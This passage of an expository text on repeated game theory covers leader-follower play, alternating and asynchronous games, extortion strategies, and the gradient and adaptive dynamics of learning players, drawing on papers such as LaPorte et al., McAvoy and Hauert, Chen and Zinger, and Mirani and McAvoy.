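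There is still an equilibrium close to the leader's outcome. X plays down 99% of the time, and Y plays right whenever he sees down and about half the time when he sees up. X then gets about 1.99 instead of the full 2. But there is also an equilibrium in which X always plays up, Y always plays left and both get 1, so X can no longer be sure of the leader's advantage.

The commitments in the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes are less fragile. If Y expects X to lead as the first table describes and ignores what he sees, X still has no reason to deviate. An extortioner depends much more on what Y can see. She could earn 5 per round by always defecting against a Y who always cooperates, so Y has to be able to tell that she has not done so.

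## Theory of moving first within each round

When X commits to a strategy, Y knows her whole plan before he chooses his own. In a leader–follower game, the follower learns only the leader's action in the current round, but he learns it before he acts. If the leader chooses at random, the follower sees the result of the draw and not just the odds.

### Four rules for a follower

LaPorte and colleagues ask whether equilibria of the simultaneous game remain equilibria when one player can see the other's move. They call a pair of strategies leader–follower stable if neither player could gain by switching to a strategy that also reacts to the other's current action. Such a pair is still an equilibrium whichever player leads. Nothing changes for the leader, because a follower who keeps to the original strategy ignores the leader's current action.

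If both strategies are deterministic, every equilibrium passes this test. Y can already work out X's next action from the past, so he learns nothing new by seeing it. Generous tit-for-tat is a harder case. Two players who use it always cooperate, but if Y defects, X decides at random whether to forgive him, and Y, as the follower, can see the result before he replies.

Testing a memory-one pair for leader–follower stability requires checking only four rules for the follower, Y: always cooperate, always defect, copy the leader, or do the opposite. The next action of the leader, X, depends only on the outcome of this round, which consists of the action Y has just seen and Y's reply. Earlier rounds therefore don't affect Y's prospects. Y has two possible replies to each of X's two actions, which gives four rules without randomising.

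Here is what the four rules earn against generous tit-for-tat at the standard payoffs, without discounting:

| Follower's rule | x = 1/4 | x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Copy | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 2 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | 2.86 | 3.33 |

With x = 1/4, the pair is stable because no rule earns more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but with x = 1/2, doing the opposite earns more.

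Every leader–follower stable pair is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so a pair that passes these four tests does not need the usual 32. When strategies have n rounds of memory, the follower's rules need only n − 1. With two rounds of memory, this leaves 1,024 rules to test instead of about 2.1 million.

### Why memory-one equilibria survive

A pair that fails the four-rule test could still be an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, but LaPorte and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-action games, all equilibria in the main memory-one classes pass the test, with or without a patient player. In these classes, seeing the other player's current move can make a profitable deviation more profitable, but it can't make an unprofitable one profitable.

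For strategies that sustain cooperation, the proof compares two opponents of X. One is the follower who does the opposite of X's move, so he defects as soon as he sees her cooperate. The other can't see X's move, and he defects after CC and cooperates after anything else. He therefore cooperates until X happens to cooperate too, which produces CC, and then defects in the next round, when she is certain to cooperate.

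His sequence of outcomes is the follower's sequence with a round of CC inserted before each defection. His average payoff therefore lies between 3 and the follower's, so either both earn more than 3 or neither does. Against generous tit-for-tat with x = 1/4, he averages 2.91 and the follower 2.86. With x = 1/2, he averages 3.2 and the follower 3.33.

Equalizers also still work when X moves first, even though two equalizers usually randomise in every round. Take the equalizer (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which holds Y's average at 2. If Y moves second and does the opposite of X, X cooperates in two fifths of the rounds. Y gets 5 in those rounds and 0 in the others, so his average is still 2. X corrects each departure from her target in the next round, based on the moves both players made, so what Y knew when he moved does not matter.

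The same reasoning applies to extortion. If X plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) and the follower always plays the opposite of X's move in that round, X averages 3.25 and the follower averages 1.75. X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is still three times the follower's.

Sight does defeat a player who fixes a payoff by choosing with constant probabilities, as with the coin toss in matching pennies.

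### An equilibrium that a follower can break

With two rounds of memory, an equilibrium of the simultaneous game can stop being an equilibrium when one player moves first within each round. LaPorte and colleagues give an example in the snowdrift game. Each player cooperates if no one has defected in the last two rounds, and otherwise cooperates with a probability close to 3/7. If both use this strategy, they always cooperate and get 3 per round.

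At exactly 3/7, a player who has to move without seeing X's action gets the same average from either choice:

| Y's action after a defection | If X cooperates (3/7) | If X defects (4/7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 2.5 | 19/7 ≈ 2.71 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 19/7 ≈ 2.71 |
| Do the opposite of X | 5 | 2.5 | 25/7 ≈ 3.57 |

Only a follower can use the rule in the last row.

In the simultaneous game, Y gains 2 by defecting once and then loses 2/7 in every round until cooperation returns. For it to return, X has to cooperate by chance in two successive rounds, even if Y cooperates throughout. This takes 70/9 rounds on average, or about 7.8, so Y's expected loss is 20/9, slightly more than the 2 he gained. With discounting, the deviation remains unprofitable if δ is at least about 0.985.

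A follower can defect once and then play the opposite of X's move in every later round. Each of those rounds contains a defection, so X never stops randomising, and the follower averages 3.57 instead of 3.

He gains because he can match his reply to each random draw. The probability 3/7 makes cooperating and defecting equally good on average, but defecting is better when X cooperates and cooperating is better when she defects. If he couldn't see her move, he would have to guess it. Waiting a round would solve this against a memory-one strategy, but not here, because a single lucky CC does not make X certain to cooperate next.

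X averages 55/14, or about 3.93, since the follower makes sure that exactly one of them shovels in every round. The equilibrium breaks down because the follower finds an arrangement that is better for both players.

Memory-one equilibria can also fail if the stage game has a third action. In another of the paper's examples, each player gets 10 if both choose C or both choose D, and −20 if one chooses C and the other D. If both choose the third action, E, each gets 0, and if only one does, each gets −1. Both players play E until someone departs from it, and then choose between C and D with about equal probability. A deviator who can't see the other's move gets at most about −1 per round afterwards, but a follower can match every move and get 10 instead of 0.

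Neither example depends on exact payoffs. LaPorte and colleagues therefore advise caution about stable strategies with longer memory, whose stability may hold only when moves are simultaneous. Their concern includes both opponents who read faces well and machine-learning systems that predict a player's next move. Their positive results apply even if the follower is sometimes wrong, since a follower may ignore what he sees. However, players may not reach the equilibria that survive, and in the paper's simulations cooperation declines as leader–follower rounds become more common.

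### Taking turns

In the alternating donation game, both players are in a follower's position, because each sees the other's latest action before moving. Each act of cooperation has its own cost c and benefit b, so the payoffs do not depend on how the moves are grouped. *Adaptive dynamics of alternating Prisoner's Dilemma with memory N* (2026) groups them into rounds with a fixed leader.

Park and colleagues prove that a player facing a memory-one opponent in this game needs to remember only the opponent's last move. To find the best reply, the player need only compare always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and its opposite. These are again the four follower rules, because tit-for-tat now copies an action the other player has just taken.

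If nobody makes mistakes, the memory-one strategies that sustain cooperation, those that sustain defection, and the equalizers are all the same as in the simultaneous donation game. Park and colleagues call this equivalence unexpected, but it fits the finding that memory-one equilibria remain equilibria under leader–follower play.

One class of equilibria, in which play alternates between CD and DC, disappears when players take turns. In the simultaneous game, the histories CC and DD never occur in these equilibria, so the players can reserve them for punishment. If both players alternate between C and D in a turn-taking game, the combined sequence is C, C, D, D, and all four possible histories occur. Each player then reverses their own last action whatever the other did, so either could gain by always defecting.

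### Recovering from a mistake

The order of moves has a larger effect when players make mistakes. In the following table, two players use the same strategy and cooperate until Y defects by accident.

| Strategy | Y (mistake) | X | Y | X | Y | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| Firm-but-fair | D | D | C | C | C | C |

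In the simultaneous game, two win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation together after a mistake. When they take turns, Y returns to cooperation first. X has just defected against a cooperator, which is a success by her rule, so she defects again. They repeat the pattern D, D, C until another mistake, and each cooperates only a third of the time.

Firm-but-fair is (1, 0, 1, 1). It differs from win-stay lose-shift only in cooperating after DC, when the player has exploited a cooperator, and this is enough to restore cooperation. Marcus Frean's 1994 study of games without synchrony favoured a strategy of this kind, although Frean assigned payoffs to pairs of moves instead of single moves.

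Sigmund and Nowak (1994), in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, found that taking turns favours generous tit-for-tat, whereas the simultaneous game often favours win-stay lose-shift. They report that win-stay lose-shift can succeed in the alternating game only with a longer memory.

They also found that two reactive strategies earn the same payoffs in both versions, although the sequence of moves can differ. A reactive player's overall rate of cooperation depends only on the other player's rate, and in the donation game these two rates determine the payoffs. For example, two tit-for-tat players with rare errors cooperate half the time in either version, but they get stuck exploiting each other in turn only in the simultaneous game.

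### Why cooperation has to involve chance

Park and colleagues find every memory-one strategy that sustains cooperation in the alternating game with errors. All of them randomise. If errors are rare, the conditions are approximately

p₁ = p₃ = 1, p₂ ≤ 1 − c/b and p₄ = 1 − c/b.

The strategies range from generous tit-for-tat, with p₂ = p₄ = 1 − c/b, to a stochastic version of firm-but-fair, with p₂ = 0. When b = 3c, both strategies cooperate with probability 2/3 after mutual defection.

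The need to randomise follows from the four-rule result. Both players use the same strategy, so it must be a best reply to itself. If Y always preferred to cooperate after X defects, the strategy would be always-cooperate, which a defector can exploit. If he always preferred to defect, it would be tit-for-tat. But against a tit-for-tat player, Y loses c by cooperating and gains nearly b on the next turn, so he should cooperate even after a defection. Y must therefore be indifferent between cooperating and defecting after X defects.

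The value of p₄ makes Y indifferent between cooperating and defecting. After mutual defection, X cooperates with probability p₄ if Y defects again, but for certain if he cooperates. Y therefore loses c by cooperating and gains (1 − p₄)b, and these are equal when p₄ = 1 − c/b.

Indifference also makes cooperation less secure. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat do as well against any of these strategies as the strategy does against itself, so either can spread by chance, and none of the strategies is evolutionarily stable. In the simultaneous game, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable when b exceeds 2c and errors are sufficiently rare, because every alternative then does worse against it.

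### What a player can enforce when moves alternate

X can still enforce payoff relations when the players take turns. In *Autocratic strategies for alternating games*, Alex McAvoy and Christoph Hauert show that without discounting, the extortionate strategies of the simultaneous donation game work unchanged, whoever moves first. With discounting, X has to adapt the strategy to the order of moves, but the minimum δ is the same in all three cases:

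δ ≥ (b + χc)/(χb + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, extortion with χ = 2 requires δ to be at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

X's reply can make up for the apparent disadvantage of moving second. An equalizer who moves second cooperates more often after Y cooperates than after he defects, and the difference in probability is c/(δb). Discounted by one turn, this difference is worth c to Y, which exactly offsets the cost of his cooperation, so his payoff is the same whatever he does.

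The order of moves does change the payoffs that X can choose for him:

| | Highest payoff X can fix for Y | With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| X moves first | (b − δc)/(1 + δ) | 1.22 |
| Y moves first | (δb − c)/(1 + δ) | 0.78 |

The lower limit is 0 in both cases, and the upper limit is what Y gets if both always cooperate. Y does better when X moves first because he receives a benefit before he incurs a cost.

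McAvoy and Hauert also consider random alternation, in which X moves with probability ω on each turn. Without discounting, she can extort only if

ω ≥ (b + χc)/((χ + 1)(b + c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, she needs half the moves to enforce equal payoffs, 42% of them for χ = 2, and 38% for χ = 3. She needs more than a quarter however large χ is.

The player who moves more often can therefore enforce more. McAvoy and Hauert apply this to chimpanzees, among whom subordinates groom dominant animals more than the reverse. The subordinate has more ways to control the payoffs but bears more of the costs. If the subordinate, X, makes two thirds of the moves and both animals always cooperate, X averages 0.33 and the dominant animal, Y, averages 1.67. If Y cooperates unconditionally, X can extort with χ = 2, raising her average to 0.76 and lowering Y's to 0.38.

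### When patient players must coordinate

An action in the donation game ends once it produces its payoffs, but other decisions, such as a firm's choice of technology, last until someone revises them. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (1996; published in *Econometrica* in 1997), Lagunoff and Matsui prove that this inertia can remove every bad equilibrium from some games.

They consider pure coordination games, in which the players' payoffs are identical apart from scale. For example, both players might get 4 if they choose A, 2 if they choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Both choose at the start and then take turns revising. Each action stays in place until its owner's next turn, and in every period the players receive the payoffs from the current pair of actions.

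If the players always revised simultaneously, they might choose B forever. If they take turns and δ is above 1/2, they cannot choose B forever in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof has three steps.

1. Once both have chosen A, they stay there. Let v be the lowest payoff that could follow from that position in any equilibrium. The player whose turn it is can keep A, which gives 4 now and at least v from the next period on. So v ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δv, which means that v is at least 4, the highest payoff in the game.
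2. If X has chosen A and it is Y's turn, he joins her, because this gives him 4 in every period from then on.
3. If both have chosen B, whoever moves next can switch to A. That player gets 0 for one period and 4 afterwards, a discounted average of 4δ. Staying at B forever would give only 2, so switching is better when δ is above 1/2.

The players anticipate all this and choose A from the start. The first step holds for any δ, but the third requires patience.

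Threats can normally support other outcomes, as in the folk theorem, but they fail here because a punishment hurts the punisher as much as its target. To make a player leave A, the threatened loss would have to exceed the immediate loss from leaving. The punisher would share the threatened loss, and so would carry out the punishment only under threat of a still larger loss, and so on. Payoffs have a lower limit, so the threats cannot keep growing. This argument needs discounting, because a temporary loss does not affect a long-run average.

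Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any finite number of players and to random timing, as long as two players never revise at the same moment.

### How far the result extends

The requirement of identical payoffs is much more restrictive. The stag hunt fails it, because a hare hunter gets 3 when the other player, hunting stag, gets 0. Lagunoff and Matsui point out that a folk theorem by Prajit Dutta applies to alternating-move games in which the two players' payoffs can vary independently.

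Yoon (2001), in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, proves a more general version. If no two players have equivalent payoffs and everyone gets to move within some fixed number of periods, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minimax levels. In the stag hunt, these include payoffs barely better than those from hunting hare forever. Even a small change to one player's payoffs in the A and B game restores these equilibria, although δ may have to be very close to 1.

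When moves are not simultaneous, a player who deviates may get another turn before the others can start the punishment. The strategies in Yoon's proof therefore lengthen the punishment each time the same player deviates again during this delay.

Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, brings the two results together by calculating how low a player's payoff can go when others may share that player's interests. Both players in this example have the same payoffs:

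| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 1 |
| Down | 2 | 0 |

The column player can hold the row player to the ordinary minimax level of 1 by choosing right, but this also hurts the column player, who would rather switch to left. With simultaneous moves, the harshest punishment is down and right, where a player who changes alone can get at most 2, so the effective lower limit is 2. If the players take turns, one can move to up and the other to left, and the limit rises to 3, the best payoff in the game. Wen's (2002) *Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves* also proves a folk theorem whose lower limit depends on the order of moves. Yoon finds that when the players' payoffs are not equivalent, the limit in his folk theorem is the ordinary minimax level, whatever the order.

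These folk theorems concern very patient players. Lagunoff and Matsui show that moderate patience can still lead to the best outcome in games of common interest, where one outcome is best for both players but their payoffs may differ elsewhere. For example, suppose both players get 10 in the best outcome and at most 3 in any other, with a lowest payoff of 0. They must reach the best outcome if δ is between 0.3 and about 0.51, because a player is then patient enough to accept a temporary loss to get there, but impatient enough that the immediate loss from leaving outweighs anything the other player could threaten. This condition is only sufficient, and the stag hunt does not meet it when its highest payoff is 4 and its second-highest is 3.

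A deadline can replace the limit on patience. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2018) study players who prepare their actions in advance and get separate, random opportunities to revise them before the deadline. Only their final choices count. In two-player games of common interest, including the stag hunt, the best outcome is again the only equilibrium outcome.

Their result also covers two-by-two games with two strict equilibria that the players rank differently, like the battle of the sexes and the snowdrift game. Except in special cases, only one of the two equilibria can occur, and which one depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise. The versions used here are symmetric, so they are among the special cases if both players revise equally often.

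## Calculations with players who follow the payoff gradient

Two players could stay at an equilibrium, but they have to reach it first, and they may know very little about the game. One of the simplest ways to learn is to try small changes in one's own strategy and keep moving in the direction that raises one's payoff fastest, called the payoff gradient. A player who follows it needs no theory about the other player, but may stop at a strategy that is better than all its close neighbours and still much worse than the best one available.

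### Climbing with a single probability

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analyse the most basic case in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, first presented in 2000. Their players have no memory. X chooses her first action with probability x and Y chooses his with probability y. Each sees the other's current probability and keeps making tiny adjustments to their own. X's gradient is the difference between what her two actions earn against Y's current mixture. In the stag hunt, her gradient is 3y − 2, which is positive when y is above 2/3.

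| Game | X's gradient | Y's gradient | Where the players end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 − y | −1 − x | both defect |
| Snowdrift | 1.5 − 3.5y | 1.5 − 3.5x | the driver who was likelier to shovel at the start always shovels, and the other never does |
| Stag hunt | 3y − 2 | 3x − 2 | stag if x + y starts above 4/3, hare if it starts below |
| Battle of the sexes | 6y − 2 | 6x − 4 | X's favourite if x + y starts above 1, Y's if it starts below |
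| Matching pennies | 4y − 2 | 2 − 4x | they circle around x = y = 1/2 forever |

In the stag hunt, this makes hare the more likely outcome. If all starting pairs are equally likely, only two in nine lead to stag.

Matching pennies is the only one of the five games in which the players never settle. When X gains by playing heads more often, Y gains by playing tails more often, which then makes tails better for X, and so on. If they start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, they stay on a circle of radius 0.3 around the equilibrium, and X's expected payoff varies between −0.18 and 0.18. Over each full circle it averages zero, the same as at the equilibrium. If they start too far out for their circle to fit inside the square of possible probabilities, they move along the square's edge until they reach a circle that fits.

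Singh and colleagues prove that in every two-by-two game, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or they cycle and the average payoffs converge to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium. With steps of a fixed size, the cycles would slowly widen, because each step follows a straight line and so ends slightly further out. The theorem for finite steps therefore assumes that the steps shrink over time, for example in proportion to k^(−2/3) at step k.

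In the prisoner's dilemma, however, these learners always end up with a payoff of 1 each, no matter how often they play. They can't respond to what the other player did, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

### Climbing against an extortioner

Now give Y one round of memory, so that he has four probabilities to adjust, q = (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄), and let X keep her strategy fixed. Y's gradient lists how fast his average payoff s_Y changes with each of them:

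(∂s_Y/∂q₁, ∂s_Y/∂q₂, ∂s_Y/∂q₃, ∂s_Y/∂q₄).

At each step he adds a small multiple of this gradient to q. He then resets any probability above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0.

Press and Dyson asked what happens if such a player starts by always defecting against an extortioner. At the standard payoffs, the gradient there is

(0, 0, 0, 15/(1 + 4χ)).

The first three entries are zero because mutual defection is the only outcome that ever occurs, so what Y would do after any other outcome makes no difference yet. The fourth can be worked out by following a single act of cooperation. It costs Y 1, since he gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. The extortioner may then cooperate in return, and on average she does so for (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1) rounds before going back to defection. In each of those rounds Y, who is defecting again, gets 5 instead of 1. His net gain is

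4(χ + 4)/(4χ + 1) − 1 = 15/(4χ + 1).

With χ = 5 this is about 0.71. The gain is smaller when the extortioner is greedier, but it is always positive, so Y starts to cooperate after mutual defection. Once he does, the other three entries become positive too.

Press and Dyson then computed complete climbs by Y against an extortioner, X, with χ = 5. Y might find some of his probabilities easier to change than others, so they showed ten runs with different weights on the four directions. In all ten, and in many more they tried, Y reached his highest possible payoff of 1.59 and X reached 3.94. They thought such a climb probably always exists, at least at the standard payoffs, but did not prove it.

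### When every upward path reaches the top

The proof came two years later, in Chen and Zinger's *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2014). It covers every zero-determinant strategy that makes the two payoffs rise and fall together, including extortion, generosity and tit-for-tat. Y can take any route, not only the steepest, as long as he keeps raising his payoff, never stops where a further small change would raise it, and doesn't slow down so much that he never arrives. If 2P < S + T < 2R, every such path leads to the maximum payoffs for both players. The standard payoffs meet this condition, since 2 < 5 < 6.

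This works because none of the four entries of Y's gradient is ever negative, so more cooperation never lowers his payoff, whatever he currently does. Because the payoffs lie on a rising line, Chen and Zinger can check this with X's payoff instead of Y's. They show that the derivative of X's payoff with respect to one of Y's probabilities, multiplied by a positive number, splits into factors that are linear in each of the other three. Such a factor takes its extreme values at the corners, where each of the three probabilities is 0 or 1, so it is enough to check eight cases for each factor.

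Y may not end up as an unconditional cooperator. If X always cooperates after mutual cooperation, Y needs only q₁ = 1 to keep cooperating, because the other histories no longer occur. Otherwise Y also needs q₂ = 1, which means cooperating after X exploits him.

Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extend the theorem to discounted games, in which Y also has to choose how to open. The same condition on the payoffs applies, and δ has to be high enough for such strategies to exist (above 1/2 at the standard payoffs). More cooperation never hurts Y except in the opening move, where at some strategies he gains by cooperating less often. This does not stop his gradient ascent, because once his other four probabilities have risen as far as they can, he also gains by opening with cooperation more often.

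### Where a climber gets stuck

The condition on S + T is essential. In *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, Mirani and McAvoy (2021) ran gradient climbs in prisoner's dilemmas that violate it and found that Y often stops too early.

One of their games has R, S, T, P = 4, 0, 5, 3, so S + T is less than 2P. Press and Dyson's formula already shows the problem. For general payoffs, the fourth entry of the gradient at full defection is

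(T − S)(S + T − 2P)/((P − S) + χ(T − P)),

which is negative whenever S + T < 2P. With these payoffs and χ = 1 it equals −1. A single act of cooperation costs Y 3 and brings him one round in which he gains only 2. He would get 4 instead of 3 if he cooperated all the time, but every small step in that direction makes him worse off.

When S + T is greater than 2R, a climber can stop at mutual cooperation even though taking turns would pay more. With R, S, T, P = 2, −1, 7, 0, two players who alternate between CD and DC average 3 each. Mirani and McAvoy let X play (1, 0.12, 0.88, 0), which keeps the two payoffs equal, and started Y from 100,000 random strategies:

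| Where Y ends up | Payoff to each player | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and defects in turn, whatever X does | 2.79 | 84,247 |
| Alternates less regularly | 2.67 | 4,728 |
| Cooperates after mutual cooperation | 2.00 | 11,025 |

In the last row, Y's q₁ reached 1 before he had learned to alternate. From then on both players always cooperate, so the other three entries of his gradient are zero and he has no way of noticing that he could do better.

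They repeated the exercise for 100 zero-determinant strategies in each of three games, with χ from 1 to 20 and 100 random starts against each strategy. The last column is an average over the strategies with more than one end point.

| R, S, T, P | Condition | Strategies of X with more than one end point | Runs that stop below the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 7, 0 | S + T > 2R | 71 of 100 | about 8% |
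| 3, −1, 9, 0 | S + T > 2R | 78 of 100 | about 15% |
| 4, 0, 5, 3 | S + T < 2P | 100 of 100 | about 15% |

So against these strategies Y usually still reaches his highest possible payoff. He can do much worse if X's strategy doesn't enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs, and this can happen at the standard payoff values. Most of the 1,000 random memory-one strategies that Mirani and McAvoy tested had a single end point, but the exceptions were worse. Against X = (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), which is almost grim trigger, 61% of Y's climbs ended in permanent defection, where Y got 1.06 and X got 0.99. If Y had always cooperated, he would have got 2.57 and X would have got 3.29.

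Y gets stuck because raising any one of his probabilities of cooperating a little does not help. If he cooperates once after mutual defection, X cooperates next with probability 0.018 instead of 0.015, which gains him almost nothing. X cooperates for hundreds of rounds only if both happen to cooperate in the same round and Y then keeps cooperating, which requires several of his probabilities to be high at once.

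In another case, Y's stopping point matters mostly to X. Against her strategy (0.860, 0, 0.225, 0.252), Y can stop at always-defect, always-cooperate or win-stay lose-shift. He gets between 1.81 and 1.87 at all three, but X gets 0.80, 3.77 or 2.83 respectively, so she cannot count on Y's self-interest to give her the payoff she planned for.

Mirani and McAvoy also prove that in any symmetric two-by-two game, if X's strategy is neither an equalizer nor the rule of always repeating her own last action, Y can stop climbing only at a strategy in which at least one of his probabilities after the four outcomes is 0 or 1. Against an equalizer, Y's payoff is the same whatever he does, so he has no gradient to follow.

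Y did better on the whole, but not reliably, when he tried random nearby changes to his strategy instead of following the gradient. Across 100 of X's awkward strategies, about half of the increases in the size of these changes raised Y's average payoff, and 16% lowered it. Mistakes in play helped much more. When Y sometimes did the opposite of what he intended, every climb reached the best payoff to two decimal places, in tests covering 1,000 strategies of X, with 500 starts each, in all three kinds of prisoner's dilemma. Mistakes make every history occur now and then, so Y always gets some information about what he would gain by changing his response to it. The climb can still take a long time. With one mistake in a thousand moves, a climber facing the near-grim strategy above lingered close to permanent defection before escaping.

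### When both players climb

So far X has stood still. If she climbs too, each player's gradient keeps changing as the other moves. Theorists usually simplify this with adaptive dynamics, a method that Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1990. Everyone in a large population uses the same strategy p, rare mutants use slightly different ones, and the population moves in the direction in which a mutant would gain most. If A(p, p′) is the payoff of p against p′, each entry of p changes at the rate

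dpᵢ/dt = ∂A(p, p′)/∂pᵢ, evaluated at p′ = p.

The same equation describes two individual climbers who start with the same strategy and learn equally fast, since they will always make identical changes.

The equation is easiest to solve for reactive strategies in the donation game. Let p_C and p_D be the probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperates or defects, and let r = p_C − p_D. Balabanova and colleagues split the motion into a part that raises the players' joint payoff and a part that widens a player's lead over the other. Added together, these give

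dp_C/dt = p_D·K and dp_D/dt = (1 − p_C)·K, with K = (br − c)/((1 − r)²(1 + r)).

Both probabilities therefore rise if r is above c/b and fall if it is below. Neither changes at r = c/b, which is the condition for an equalizer.

The equations also imply that (1 − p_C)² + p_D² never changes. This is the squared distance from tit-for-tat, which has p_C = 1 and p_D = 0, so a population moves along an arc of a circle centred on tit-for-tat. Here are three examples with b = 2c:

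| Starting p_C, p_D | r at the start | Final p_C, p_D | Final rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.70 | 1, 0.22 | 100% |
| 0.6, 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.62, 0.12 | 23% |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.46, 0 | 0% |

The first population ends up playing generous tit-for-tat, and its final generosity, 0.22, equals its initial distance from tit-for-tat. The second also becomes more cooperative at first, but it forgives faster than it learns to reward cooperation, so r falls to 1/2 and the population stops at an equalizer. The third starts out friendlier than the other two and cooperates most often after a defection. But it barely distinguishes between cooperators and defectors, so its members gain by defecting.

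### Extortioners who meet each other

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, apply the method to strategies that enforce a line. They describe each strategy by its baseline κ, which is what it earns against itself, and by the slope s of its line, which is the inverse of χ. A player with baseline κ₁ and slope s₁ who faces κ₂ and s₂ gets the payoff at which their lines cross:

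[(1 − s₂)κ₂ + s₂(1 − s₁)κ₁]/(1 − s₁s₂).

When the baselines are equal, the slopes cancel out and both players get κ. A mutant who changes only the slope gains nothing, so the slope stays constant. A mutant who changes only the baseline does gain or lose, and the equations become

ds/dt = 0 and dκ/dt = s/(1 + s).

In a population of extortioners with χ = 3 at the standard payoffs, each earns 1 against the others. A mutant with the same χ but a baseline of 1.1 gets 1.025 against them, while an extortioner who meets the mutant gets 1.075. The extortioner always gets more in such an encounter, but in a very large population extortioners hardly ever meet the mutant, so they earn about 1 on average, which is less than the mutant's 1.025. The baseline κ therefore rises at a constant rate of 1/4 until it reaches 3, when the extortioners have become generous players with the same χ.

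The reverse happens if the slope is negative, so that one player can gain only when the other loses. The baseline then falls, and the population ends up close to always-defect. Since the slope never changes, gradual improvement cannot take a population from one group to the other. That requires chance, which plays a larger part in finite populations.

X gained from extortion when Y followed the payoff gradient because X kept her own strategy fixed. But if extortioners also adjust their strategies to raise their own payoffs, they give up extortion.

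### General memory-one strategies and longer memories

Few memory-one strategies enforce a line, and the equations for the rest are much harder to solve. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) give a partial picture in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* by calculating the direction of change at 6,561 evenly spaced strategies, with a benefit ten times the cost. All four cooperation probabilities rise at 1,424 of these strategies (22%) and fall at 3,269 (50%). So even with a benefit this large relative to the cost, a population in the middle of the range is more likely to start by becoming less cooperative, though some of these populations may reverse direction later.

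LaPorte and colleagues also find that some strategies cannot turn into others by following the payoff gradient. In every symmetric two-by-two game, players who start out responding to CD and DC in the same way continue to do so. Such players react only to how many of the two cooperated, as grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift do. They can never learn tit-for-tat, because it responds to CD and DC in opposite ways. A population that is more cooperative after CD than after DC cannot reach tit-for-tat either, since it would first have to respond to both outcomes alike, and would then always do so.

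If all four probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, the only resting points are equalizers. A population can also come to rest at full cooperation, with p₁ = 1, even if its strategy is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose b = 5 and c = 3, and everyone plays (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round. A mutant who defects once gains 3 in that round, but then loses 4 in total over the three rounds it takes, on average, before mutual cooperation returns. Occasional defection therefore lowers the mutant's payoff, and the population stays at full cooperation. A player who always defects gets an average of 2.5, which is more than 2, because the others then cooperate half the time. But players who follow the payoff gradient change their strategy only slightly at each step, so they never switch to always defecting.

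In the donation game, the paths also come in pairs. Exchanging the roles of cooperation and defection in any path gives a second path that runs in the opposite direction. In the first row of the table for reactive strategies, for instance, the population moves from (0.8, 0.1) to (1, 0.22). The paired path leads from (0.78, 0) to (0.9, 0.2), an earlier and partly overlapping stretch of the same arc.

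Balabanova and colleagues prove that this pairing exists for any number of remembered rounds. The motion also always splits into a joint-payoff part and a payoff-lead part. Tit-for-tat is a resting point of the payoff-lead part, however long the memory, because nobody can get ahead of a tit-for-tat player in the long run. In the donation game, the joint-payoff part is proportional to b − c and the payoff-lead part to b + c, so when cooperation produces only a small surplus, players mostly move towards a lead over each other. With one round of memory, the payoff-lead part alone keeps a population at a constant distance from tit-for-tat, but numerical checks show that this fails with two rounds. These results describe the shape of the paths and do not establish that a longer memory leads to more cooperation.

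### Anticipating the other player's learning

All these climbers treat the other player's strategy as fixed at each step, although it is about to change. LOLA, or learning with opponent-learning awareness, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues presented in 2018, corrects for this. If X and Y each adjust one probability, x and y, and Y's next step has size η, X moves in the direction

∂s_X/∂x + η(∂s_X/∂y)(∂²s_Y/∂x∂y).

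The extra term measures how a change in x alters Y's next step and how that affects X's payoff. In matching pennies it equals −8η(2x − 1), which pulls X back towards 1/2. If both players learn this way, their strategies spiral into the equilibrium instead of circling it endlessly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the term gives X a reason to reciprocate. In the donation game, for example, a Y who follows the payoff gradient becomes more cooperative only if X's p_C − p_D exceeds c/b, and an ordinary gradient learner ignores this benefit of raising p_C − p_D. Foerster and colleagues' learners cooperated, playing much like tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary gradient learners mostly learned to defect.

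Mirani and McAvoy consider a related plan, in which X ignores Y's current strategy and adjusts her own so that his best reply is the one she wants. This works only if Y can reach his best reply by following his payoff gradient. If X chose the near-grim strategy because Y's best reply to it gives her 3.29, she would get 0.99 in most of their runs.

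## Simulations of evolving populations

A player Y who follows his payoff gradient gives in to an extortioner partly because he has no other opponent. In a population, extortioners also meet each other, and players can copy anyone who is doing better. New strategies can differ completely from existing ones, so the population does not have to improve in small steps.

### How the simulations work

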